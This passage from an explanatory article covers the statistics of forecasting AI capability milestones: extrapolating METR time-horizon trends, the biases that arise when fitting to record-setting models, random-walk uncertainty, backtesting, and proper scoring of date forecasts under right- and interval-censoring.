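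The steady doubling is also an assumption. Fithian points out that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 include the easy stretch, so they could exaggerate future growth. The later readings, all beyond that stretch, are somewhat reassuring. The horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5, and about every 124 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and the 40 hours reported for November 2026.

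Some errors affect many models at once. METR measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If people really needed half as long for the long tasks, the horizons of recent models would roughly halve, while GPT-4's, which depends on short tasks, would hardly change. The doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 to about 151 days, and one more doubling would be needed to reach the target. Together these changes would move the forecast date for a 167-hour horizon from September 2027 to May 2028, and testing more models on the same tasks wouldn't reveal the mistake.

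Using two forecasting methods may not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two ways of forecasting technology costs, one based on time and the other on cumulative production. When one forecast was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Finally, the pace may change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the horizon had started growing 1.9 times as fast right after Claude Opus 4.5, the wait for a 167-hour horizon would have dropped from 651 days to 343. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible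 interpretations. *METR Time Horizons* instead predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Past readings can't show how likely such a change is, so forecasters have to judge that and widen their distributions accordingly.

### Why records are a selected sample

Forecasters usually fit these trends to models that set records when they came out. A model can hold the record partly because measurement error raised its score. Suppose METR tests three equally capable models, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. On average, the highest measurement will overstate their capability by 0.42 doublings, so a trend extended from it at the middle rate will reach any target 55 days early.

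If this overstatement stayed constant, the trend would be too high but its slope would be right. However, METR's intervals have widened, from 1.4 doublings for o3 to 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, and larger errors inflate the records more. An overstatement that grew from zero to 0.42 doublings over two years would add 0.21 doublings a year to the apparent pace. METR also skips some releases, which has the opposite effect. If a skipped model would have set a record, the series stays too low until a later model catches up.

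The record jumps when a new model comes out and then stays flat until the next one, so a trend fitted through the release dates describes the record only on the days it is set. On an average day between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the latest of METR's record models was about 50 days old. A forecast for a fixed deadline that is read straight off such a trend will therefore tend to be slightly too high.

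### The case for a curve that levels off

Exponential growth can't continue forever, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support a slowdown about as well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀)))

Here h is the horizon at release date d, γ is the ceiling and k is the steepness. The inflection point d₀ is the date when the horizon's growth, in minutes per day, peaks. METR had reported that its own fit of such a curve put this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

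Ge and colleagues' curve also fits much more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes while METR fitted the logarithms. In minutes, errors on the latest models make up most of the total, as they do when forecasts are scored in plain hours. Ge and colleagues also measured the fit on the same models they had used to choose the curve, so the close fit doesn't show how well the curve forecasts.

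In their theoretical argument, they suggest that capability comes from multiplying the contributions of separate technologies, each of which improves along its own S-curve. They say base language models improved quickly and then slowed, but training models to reason kept overall growth going from late 2024. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can grow exponentially at first but flattens after the last one passes its inflection point. Extending the exponential then means assuming that another breakthrough will arrive in time. When they fitted a version with two technologies, the inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

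The single S-curve did badly almost at once. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. METR's readings on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same version of its tasks, but the dataset ended with a model released five days before Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 reading was too uncertain to show that the ceiling was too low. Claude Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence, because even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, was above the ceiling after allowing for METR's change of task version.

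The version with two technologies is harder to reject. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. A seven-month doubling time starting from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of about 12 hours in July, and one more doubling before the plateau would give 24. The 40 hours reported for November is well above 24. Newsroom America also reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. However, METR's staff judged that none of the new evaluations designed by AI models were useful, so progress on work that needs judgment may follow a different curve.

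Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. Their broader warning still holds, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until shortly before it bends. A long-range forecast should therefore assign some probability to the trend levelling off, including some to the target never being reached.

### A random walk with drift

Forecasters who fit a line usually treat departures from it as temporary. If one model lands well above the line, the forecast for the next one hardly changes. In a random walk with drift, departures are permanent and each new level becomes the base for later growth. If y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, then over a gap of Δ years

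y(t + Δ) = y(t) + μΔ + a random shock with variance σ²Δ

The drift μ is the average growth in doublings per year, and σ measures how much a year's growth varies. Uneven spacing causes no difficulty because the expected growth and the variance both scale with the gap. With n steps over a total of S years, the estimates are

μ̂ = (last y − first y) / S

σ̂² = [1/(n − 1)] × Σ (Δyᵢ − μ̂Δtᵢ)² / Δtᵢ

For example, the last four records on version 1.1 in METR's January 2026 table have a drift of 2.42 doublings in 273 days, or 3.23 doublings a year.

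| Step | Gap (days) | Growth (doublings) | Expected from drift | Squared surprise ÷ gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

The last column adds up to 2.85. Dividing by two (n − 1) and taking the square root gives a σ of about 1.2 doublings. Most of the sum comes from the 51-day step. Measurement errors are no smaller over a short gap than over a long one, so they probably inflate this estimate. Three steps are also far too few for a reliable figure.

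A forecast h years ahead has two sources of error. Future shocks add a variance of σ²h. The drift estimate has a variance of σ²/S, and its error grows in proportion to h, which contributes σ²h²/S. The total is

error variance = σ²(h + h²/S)

If σ is 1 doubling and S is two years, the standard deviation is 1.2 doublings after one year and 2.7 after three. The 95% interval at three years extends 5.4 doublings in each direction, a factor of about 41. Ho and colleagues gave an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks for a three-year forecast, which covers only 3.5 doublings in total. Even with four years of data instead of two, the random walk would produce an interval that narrow only if σ were about 0.4 doublings.

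Fitting a line to the same data gives a much narrower band. Suppose a random walk with a σ of 1 doubling generates 12 evenly spaced readings over two years. The readings would typically scatter by about 0.4 doublings around a fitted line. The standard formula for a regression forecast would then give a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings at one year and 0.9 at three years, which is less than a third of the correct width. The band is too narrow because the line is fitted to the walk's past shocks and can't be fitted to future ones.

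Neither model is exactly right for AI. Developers build on earlier advances, so a real jump in capability usually lasts, but a lucky measurement doesn't affect later ones. A sensible model therefore treats capability as a random walk and adds a temporary error to each measurement.

Symmetric uncertainty about the growth rate produces a lopsided forecast of the date. Suppose the middle rate, 2.79 doublings a year, comes from two years of data with a σ of 1. The 95% interval for the drift is then 1.40 to 4.17 doublings a year. With no other error, the horizon reaches 167 hours between February 2027 and June 2029. The central date, September 2027, is seven months after the start of that range and 21 months before its end.

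### How the random walk did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this approach on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and polyester fibre. For each past year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the six annual costs up to that year, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

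Their formula for the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the distance in years and m is the number of yearly changes used in the estimate. The second bracket is the h + h²/S from before. The first bracket corrects for having to estimate the volatility. It equals 2 when m is 5 and is infinite when m is 3, as in the METR example. Forecasters with so little data should replace the usual 1.96 standard deviations for a 95% interval with a figure from the Student t distribution, which is 2.78 when m is 5 and 4.30 when m is 3.

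The errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to momentum, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another of the same kind. With a suitable allowance for momentum, the predicted distribution matched the actual errors well. If AI horizons behave similarly, the standard deviations above should be about 1.4 times as large, which makes them 1.7 doublings at one year and 3.8 at three.

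Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. A straight-line fit of yearly volatility against the rate of improvement, extended to a 131-day doubling time, gives a σ of about 2.1 doublings. A fit on logarithms gives 1.2. Both fits use data on costs rather than time horizons, and both are extrapolated well beyond the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing. They still suggest that a σ of 1 isn't especially cautious.

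Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they examined in detail. This favours long windows when the pace is stable. METR's estimates give faster growth in later windows, so the result applies to AI only if that apparent acceleration is mostly noise.

### Running a backtest

Forecasters can test their own method on past AI data:

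1. Choose a past date and recover the data as they stood on that day, without later models or corrections.
2. Fit the method to those data, using a window and a curve chosen in advance.
3. Issue a full predictive distribution for several distances, such as 6, 12 and 24 months.
4. Score each forecast against the reading that the resolution rule selects.
5. Move the date forward and repeat.
6. Count how often the outcome fell inside the 50% and 80% intervals.
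7. If it did so too rarely, widen the intervals, then test them on dates that played no part in choosing the new width.

The simplest way to choose the new width is to divide each error by the forecast's standard deviation, square the results and average them. The average should be about 1. If it is 2, as it would be for momentum like Farmer and Lafond's, the standard deviations need to be √2 (about 1.4) times as large. Forecasters can also check the whole distribution by recording F(y), the probability their forecast gave to values at or below the outcome y. For calibrated forecasts, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0 and 1, the forecasts are too narrow.

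The AI record is too short to set or test a forecast's width precisely. Even well-calibrated 80% intervals have a 12% chance of containing six or fewer of ten independent outcomes. Setting a 95% interval directly from past errors takes at least 19 independent errors, because with fewer, even an interval as wide as the largest error would be expected to cover less than 95% of outcomes. Farmer and Lafond overcame this by pooling many technologies. Someone forecasting a single AI series has to assume a shape for the tails of the error distribution.

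### How a backtest can flatter a method

The most obvious danger in testing a forecast on past data is using information that nobody had at the time. In March 2025, METR's published doubling time was seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes on version 1.0, that rate gave 136 minutes for the release of Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. The measured value was 289 minutes, so the forecast was 1.1 doublings too low. The same test with the January 2026 data and a doubling time of 131 days gives 254 minutes against a measured 320, a miss of only 0.3 doublings. But METR estimated the 131-day doubling time from data that already included the models of 2025.

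Revisions can mislead in the same way. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so it also lowered the measured growth rate. A backtest on the corrected data therefore uses information that forecasters didn't have before the correction.

Overlapping forecasts make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. One-year forecasts issued a month apart share 11 of their 12 months, so a single surprise affects many of them. Two years of monthly forecasts produce 24 scores but cover only about three separate years. In Farmer and Lafond's test, the 38 annual costs for transistors alone would allow 528 forecasts if there were no limit on how far ahead they could be made. To handle the overlap, they used their model to simulate histories, ran the entire forecasting exercise on each one and checked whether the real errors were unusual by comparison.

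Hindsight can also affect the choice of what to test. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no significant improvement, which a forecaster partway through that record couldn't have known. Similarly, if someone tries six methods and reports the one with the smallest error, part of that method's advantage is probably luck. The remedy is to choose the method on earlier dates and report its error on later ones.

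### A backtest and its forecasts for early 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods and then published forecasts whose target dates have since passed. The simplest methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The others first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a score with an S-curve. That measure is either Elo, a rating based on people's votes on which of two chatbot answers is better, or the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of what they have in common.

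They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested it on the next. The table shows the root mean square error for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

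Pimpale and colleagues based their actual forecasts on release date and Elo, the second-best combination, because most frontier models had an Elo rating while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the best one. Considering availability as well as error made their choice less dependent on luck in the backtest. The test periods were a greater weakness, since some lasted only two months, and they acknowledge that they had little evidence about longer forecasts. Elo ratings also shift as new models join the pool, so a strict backtest needs the ratings as they stood on each past date.

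The forecasts covered three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified for coding, Cybench for cybersecurity and RE-Bench for machine-learning research. The basic setup gave every model the same simple tools, and the optimised setup used the best publicly reported results. The target was 90% on the first two tests and a score of 1, the expert baseline, on RE-Bench.

| Test | January 2026, basic setup | January 2026, optimised setup | Target date | 95% interval for the date |
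|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The target dates assume the optimised setup, except for RE-Bench. All three intervals extend further towards late dates than early ones, as expected from the random walk. They are probably still too narrow, because Pimpale and colleagues obtained them by refitting the method to 10,000 resampled versions of their data. This measures the uncertainty in the fitted curve but doesn't account for new shocks after the data end.

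Claude Opus 4.5 is the last model before January 2026 among the milestones selected for SWE-bench Verified in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for it at launch, about six points below the forecast for the optimised setup. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models compute for longer, but this forecast was too high.

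A six-point error is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest, even though the forecast was made about a year ahead. That is a good result, but scores change slowly near the top of an S-curve, so an error in underlying capability produces a smaller error in the score there. The same capability error would have produced an error of about 11 points at scores close to 50%.

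## Scoring a predicted date, before and after the event

Pimpale and colleagues gave their RE-Bench target date a 95% interval that runs to May 2033. Waiting for the event before judging such a forecast may take more than six years, and some predicted events never happen. Scoring a date forecast before the event is possible, but the most obvious method favours people who predict early dates.

### Right-censoring

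Let T be the time from the forecast to the event, and let τ be the time from the forecast to its review. If the event happened before the review, the reviewer knows T exactly. If it didn't, the reviewer knows only that T is at least τ. Statisticians call this right-censoring, because the unknown T lies to the right of τ on a time axis. Either way, the reviewer knows the smaller of the two times, min(T, τ).

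Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Much of the theory below comes from their field, survival analysis, and some from weather forecasting.

### Why scoring only resolved cases favours early forecasts

Scoring only the events that have already happened can favor forecasts that are too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 product lifetimes, and about 21% of the products had failed after four months. When the researchers computed the CRPS on those failures alone, Penny, who expects failure too early, averaged 0.237. This was better than the 0.315 averaged by Hannah, whose forecasts are correct, because a lower CRPS is better.

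The products that fail within four months are mostly the short-lived ones. Penny expects the last part of each lifetime to average half a month instead of one. Among the early failures, the last part tended to be shorter than usual, so her bias improved her score. The products that outlived her forecasts would have worsened it, but they weren't in the sample.

The incentive to exaggerate can be extreme. A forecaster who is scored only if the event happens before τ gets the best expected score by reporting F(s)/F(τ), her probability that the event happens by s given that it happens before τ. Suppose she thinks an AI milestone has a 12% chance of arriving within a year, and the review is a year away. Her best report is that the milestone will certainly arrive within the year, because she won't be scored if it doesn't.

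A reviewer who scores old AI forecasts using only the milestones that AI has reached makes the same mistake. The sample then contains the milestones that came soonest, so people who predicted early dates look more accurate than they should.

### The same cut-off for forecast and outcome

The reviewer can fix this by applying the cut-off to the forecast as well as the outcome. The reviewer keeps F(s) for every date s before τ and places all the remaining probability, 1 − F(τ), at τ, where it means "not before the review". The reviewer then scores this clipped forecast, written [F]_τ, against min(T, τ) with any proper scoring rule.

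This works because a forecaster who believes F about T must believe [F]_τ about min(T, τ). So if S is a proper rule, then for any other report G

E_F S([F]_τ, min(T, τ)) ≤ E_F S([G]_τ, min(T, τ))

If S is strictly proper, the two sides are equal only when F and G agree on every date before τ. Forecasts for later dates don't affect the score, so forecasters have no reason to misreport them but get no credit for getting them right.

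Applied to the CRPS, the cut-off gives the threshold-weighted CRPS:

twCRPS_τ(F, t) = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

Applied to the log score, it gives the threshold-weighted log score, where f is the forecast's density:

twLog_τ(F, t) = −ln f(t) if the event came before τ, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) otherwise

The CRPS version has a simple reading. Every date s poses the question "will the event have happened by s?", and by the time of the review the answer is known for every s up to τ, whether or not the event has happened. The score adds up the Brier penalties on those questions. Taggart and colleagues' results for all five forecasters show the effect:

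| Scoring method | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS on failures within 4 months (improper) | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
| Threshold-weighted log score, 6 months | 1.475 | 1.140 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 |
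| Threshold-weighted log score, 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |

Hannah is first on all four threshold-weighted scores, but the order of the others can depend on the cut-off. On the CRPS, Omar scores better than Muli with a cut-off of six months and worse with one of twelve. Omar's extra knowledge outweighs his bias towards late dates for deadlines up to about 6.5 months, but not for deadlines beyond seven months. Both rankings are valid because they cover different ranges of dates. But an organiser who picks the cut-off after seeing the forecasts can sometimes determine who wins, so the resolution rule should specify the review dates.

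The method also works when most of the events haven't happened. Taggart and colleagues compared two Australian systems that forecast when a river will first exceed a flood level within the next seven days. In over 81% of cases for the lowest flood level, the river stayed below that level all week, but the threshold-weighted CRPS still separated the systems, with averages of 3.29 and 3.74 hours (p = 0.03). That result came from 665 forecast times at eight locations, far more than anyone has for AI milestones.

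### Cutting off only the unresolved cases

*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a different adaptation, the survival-CRPS. If the event hasn't happened by τ, the penalty is the integral of F(s)² up to τ, as in the threshold-weighted version. If the event has happened, the penalty is the full CRPS. This seems reasonable, because once an event has happened we know the answer for every later deadline too.

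Deadlines after τ count towards the score only when the event has happened, and the outcome at those deadlines is then always yes. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting their true beliefs up to τ and claiming that, if the event hasn't happened by then, it will happen immediately afterwards. *Countdown Regression* described the score as proper, but later work showed that it isn't. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation with a two-month cut-off, Penny beats Hannah on this score by 0.005 to 0.007.

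An organiser can recreate this flaw by accident if she publishes threshold-weighted CRPS values while she waits, then switches to the full CRPS for each question as soon as its event happens. Her table then consists of survival-CRPS values. She can avoid this by using the same τ for a question whether or not the event has happened. The log score doesn't have this problem because −ln f(t) doesn't depend on how the forecast spreads its probability over dates after t.

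### A worked example

Suppose two people forecast when an AI milestone will arrive, and each thinks that the chance of its arriving soon stays the same for as long as it hasn't arrived. Their forecasts are then exponential distributions,

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average wait. One forecaster expects an average wait of two years and the other expects eight. They give the first year a 39% and a 12% chance respectively.

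| Situation | Score | Mean 2 years | Mean 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event after 1 year | Threshold-weighted log score | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| No event after 1 year | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| Event at 1.5 years | Log score | 1.44 | 2.27 |
| Event at 1.5 years, review at 2 years | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.25 | 0.34 |

If a year passes without the event, the log penalty is −ln(e^(−1/m)), or 1/m. The forecaster who predicted the longer wait is ahead on both scores, because until the event happens, the better score always goes to whoever gave it less probability of happening by then. One interim score is therefore weak evidence. Even if the two-year forecast is exactly right, there is a 61% chance that the first year passes without the event and it scores worse than the eight-year forecast. The two-year forecast makes up for this when the event comes in the first year.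 If it is right, its expected log penalty at the one-year review is 0.67, against 0.92 for the eight-year forecast.

If the event comes at time t, the log penalty is ln m + t/m. The two-year forecast starts with a density four times as high as its rival's, and this advantage shrinks with every year of waiting. The penalties are equal when

ln 2 + t/2 = ln 8 + t/8

which gives t = (8/3) × ln 4, or about 3.7 years. The two-year forecast wins on the log score if the event comes before then. On the CRPS without a cut-off, it wins if the event comes before about 4.2 years.

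The final log penalty already includes the interim one, so adding the two would count the first year twice. The two-year forecast's final penalty of 1.44 is the sum of 0.50 for the first year, in which the event did not happen, and 0.94 for the date of the event given that it had not happened in that year.

The cut-off greatly affects the CRPS. For an event at 1.5 years, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.34 with a review at two years, but would be 0.39 and 2.76 without a cut-off. The second penalty rises much more because the eight-year forecast still gives substantial probability to dates long after the event, and each of those deadlines adds to its penalty.

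### Medians and intervals, but not means

Many forecasters publish only a median date or an interval. A reviewer can score a median x by its absolute error after clipping both x and the event date t at τ, which gives |min(x, τ) − min(t, τ)|. Other quantiles need unequal penalties. If a forecaster gives the event a 90% chance of happening by a certain date, the penalty is 0.9 for each year that date is too early and 0.1 for each year it is too late, again after clipping both dates.

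For an interval, the reviewer clips both ends and the outcome, then applies the interval score. Suppose two years pass without the event, and three people have given 80% intervals, so that α is 0.2:

- An interval from 1 to 6 years becomes 1 to 2 years. Its penalty is its clipped width, 1.
- An interval from 3 to 9 years shrinks to the single point 2. Its penalty is 0, because nothing has tested it yet.
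- An interval from 0.5 to 1.5 years is already wrong. Its penalty is 1 for the width plus 10 × 0.5 for the miss, or 6 in total.

This works for quantiles because clipping a distribution and then taking its median gives the same result as taking the median and then clipping it. Means don't have this property. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that an event comes at exactly two years. One puts the remaining 10% at 12 years and the other puts it at 40. Their means are 3.0 and 5.8 years, but both give the same probabilities for what a review at ten years will find, 90% for an event at two years and 10% for no event yet. Any score based on that review therefore has the same best answer for both, so it can't reward both for reporting their true means. Taggart and colleagues prove this in general.

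An average predicted date is a poor choice for long-range AI forecasts because a small probability of a very late date can move it by years. If the event might never happen, the mean is infinite. Upper quantiles are sound but slow to test. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, Lucy's and Muli's 90th percentiles both fell after a six-month review in about 97% of cases, so their scores were nearly identical even though Muli knew more.

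### Crossings between two measured models

A reviewer may know only that the event happened between two dates, which statisticians call interval-censoring. Suppose the question is when any released model first reached a 50% horizon of four hours on version 1.1 of METR's tasks. GPT-5 fell short of four hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it. A model that METR didn't test may have reached it before Claude Opus 4.5, so the date could be anywhere between the two releases.

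The log score handles it easily. If the event came after a and no later than b, the penalty is

−ln(F(b) − F(a))

This is the log score for a forecast divided into bins, as given in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023). In the worked example, suppose the reviewer knows only that the event came between 1 and 1.5 years. The two-year forecast gave that interval a 13.4% chance and the eight-year forecast 5.3%, so their penalties are 2.01 and 2.93.

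A narrow gap between readings hardly affects a comparison of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a best 80% horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and one of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. Those two readings alone would place the two-hour crossing within an 18-day gap. The probability a forecast assigns to such a short gap is roughly its density there multiplied by the gap's width, so scoring the gap instead of an exact date changes every forecast's penalty by nearly the same amount.

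The CRPS is harder to adapt. *Countdown Regression* leaves out the deadlines inside the gap, because it is unknown whether the event had happened by then. But a deadline then drops out only when the event falls near it, so the outcome again affects which deadlines are scored. If the test dates are set in advance, the reviewer can instead add up Brier penalties for those dates alone, since each test shows whether the crossing has happened. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, leave a general treatment of interval-censoring for other proper scores to future work. They point to a recent log score for such data that is strictly proper under extra assumptions about how the gaps arise.

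Those assumptions matter for AI because a new model can both cross the threshold and prompt the test that reveals the crossing. The gaps between tests then depend partly on the progress people are trying to forecast.

### Review times that vary

Forecasters rarely all make their predictions on the same day, so a single review date gives each forecast a different τ. Jonkers and colleagues show that the reviewer can score each forecast at its own τ when the cut-off is fixed by design.

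It is harder when nobody knows how long the tracking would have lasted. Suppose an organiser follows a set of milestones until funding runs out, and stops following each one when it happens. For a milestone reached after one year, there is no record of whether the organiser would otherwise have tracked it for two years or five. Jonkers and colleagues average the score over the possible cut-offs. The log score stays the same under this averaging. The CRPS for an event at time y becomes

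∫₀^y F(s)² ds + ∫_y^∞ [G(s)/G(y)] × (1 − F(s))² ds

where G(s) is the chance that tracking lasts beyond s. Each deadline after the event counts in proportion to the chance that tracking would have reached it. If tracking stops at y before the event, only the first integral remains.

The weights have to come from the process that ends the tracking. Some earlier scores use the forecast under evaluation to fill in missing dates, so a forecaster can influence the weights. Yanagisawa proved that such scores are proper when the weights are correct, but in practice the weights have to be estimated. Jonkers and colleagues simulated four patterns of censoring and scored the true distribution and four rivals in each. When they recomputed the weights from each forecast, the log score ranked the true distribution second in three patterns, and three of the other scores ranked it last in one pattern. The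 scores that Jonkers and colleagues proposed ranked it first in all four patterns.

All of this assumes that the time of the event and the end of tracking are independent, given what the forecasters could observe. The assumption holds if tracking ends on a review date fixed in advance. It fails if tracking ends because models have improved beyond what the test suite can measure, since tracking then ends soonest when progress is fastest.

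A small example shows the damage. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

- If it is fast, the time horizon reaches the target after 18 months, but the test suite runs out after 12.
- If it is slow, the horizon reaches the target after 30 months, and the suite lasts for 36.

A forecaster who gives each of the two dates a 50% chance is exactly right. When progress is fast, the reviewer learns only that there was no crossing in the first 12 months, and the forecaster's log penalty is 0. When progress is slow, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, so the average is 0.35. A rival who is certain that the crossing will come at 30 months has a penalty of 0 in both cases. This scoring method is therefore biased towards late forecasts, whereas scoring only resolved cases favours early ones.

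Better calculations can't correct this distortion afterwards. Jonkers and colleagues note that the observed data generally don't show how large it is without further assumptions. Organisers can reduce the problem by stating in advance how they will use a newer suite to resolve the question. They can also ask for the date of the crossing or the end of the suite, whichever comes first, because a reviewer can observe that date in either case. A lower bound sometimes helps too, as when METR's reading of "at least 16 hours" in May 2026 settled the date for a 16-hour threshold, though not for higher ones.

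### Events that may never happen

A forecast can assign some probability to the event never happening. F(s) then levels off below 1, and the remainder is the probability of "never". The clipped forecast needs no change, because the lump at τ covers both "later" and "never", which can't be distinguished at any finite review date.

The ordinary CRPS fails here. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to "never" and the event then happens, every later deadline adds a squared error of at least 0.04. Because there is no last deadline, the total penalty is infinite, even if the forecaster gave the right date a high probability. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only deadlines up to τ, so it stays finite.

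Events that never happen can also bias a score that is common in medicine. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, study a version of the Brier score that gives extra weight to cases that were unlikely to stay under observation. They prove that it is strictly proper if every event eventually happens. If some events never happen and tracking sometimes never ends, they find that it rewards forecasters for understating the chance that the event is still to come. For example, suppose that

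- 20% of events never happen,
- tracking never ends in half of all cases,
- 80% of cases are still under observation at the review date, leaving aside those whose event has happened, and
- the true chance of no event by that date is 60%.

Their formula then makes 54% the best report.

The bias in their derivation comes from omitting the cases in which neither the event nor an end to tracking is ever recorded, which are 10% of the total in this example. Including those cases makes 60% the best report again. In practice, marking every open question as unresolved on the review date and keeping it in the average avoids this bias. Zobolas and colleagues also suggest using at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable evaluation, but few sets of AI milestones have that many.

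### Turning a conditional date into one distribution

Surveys of long-range forecasts often ask separately whether an event will happen and, if so, when. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, did this in April and May 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The event occurs when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

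The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% turns the two answers into one distribution:

| Outcome | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 25% | 20% |
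| 2051 to 2065 | 25% | 20% |
| 2066 to 2099 | 25% | 20% |
| 2100 or later, or never | – | 20% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. Someone who misreads 2050 as the plain median will calculate a log penalty of 0.69 whether or not the panel has agreed by the end of 2050. The correct penalty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, if the panel hasn't agreed by then, and −ln 0.4, or 0.92, if it has.

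The forecast gives the five outcomes equal probability, so its log score would be 1.61 whichever one occurred. Competing forecasts that assign different probabilities can still score better or worse.

Scoring the conditional date separately would bring back the original bias. Before 2100, a reviewer could score the date only if the event had already happened, so forecasters would gain by naming early dates. With the combined distribution, the forecast also receives a penalty while the event hasn't happened.

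An early review needs one more assumption, because the survey gives no figure before 2039. If the probability rises in a straight line from mid-2026, it reaches about 6.7% by the end of 2030. The log penalty would then be 0.07 if the event hasn't happened, or 2.71 if the reviewer knows only that it has. A curve that starts slowly would give different penalties, so forecasters should publish the whole curve or agree on how to fill it in.

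### Why combining panel medians is approximate

The 40% is a product of two medians, which may not be the median of anyone's combined forecasts. Consider three panellists:

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is 27%. This shortcut would give the exact answer if panellists who thought AGI more likely also always expected it sooner. That tendency seems plausible, so the error in the Institute's case may be small, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm this.

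The experts behind those medians may disagree considerably. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

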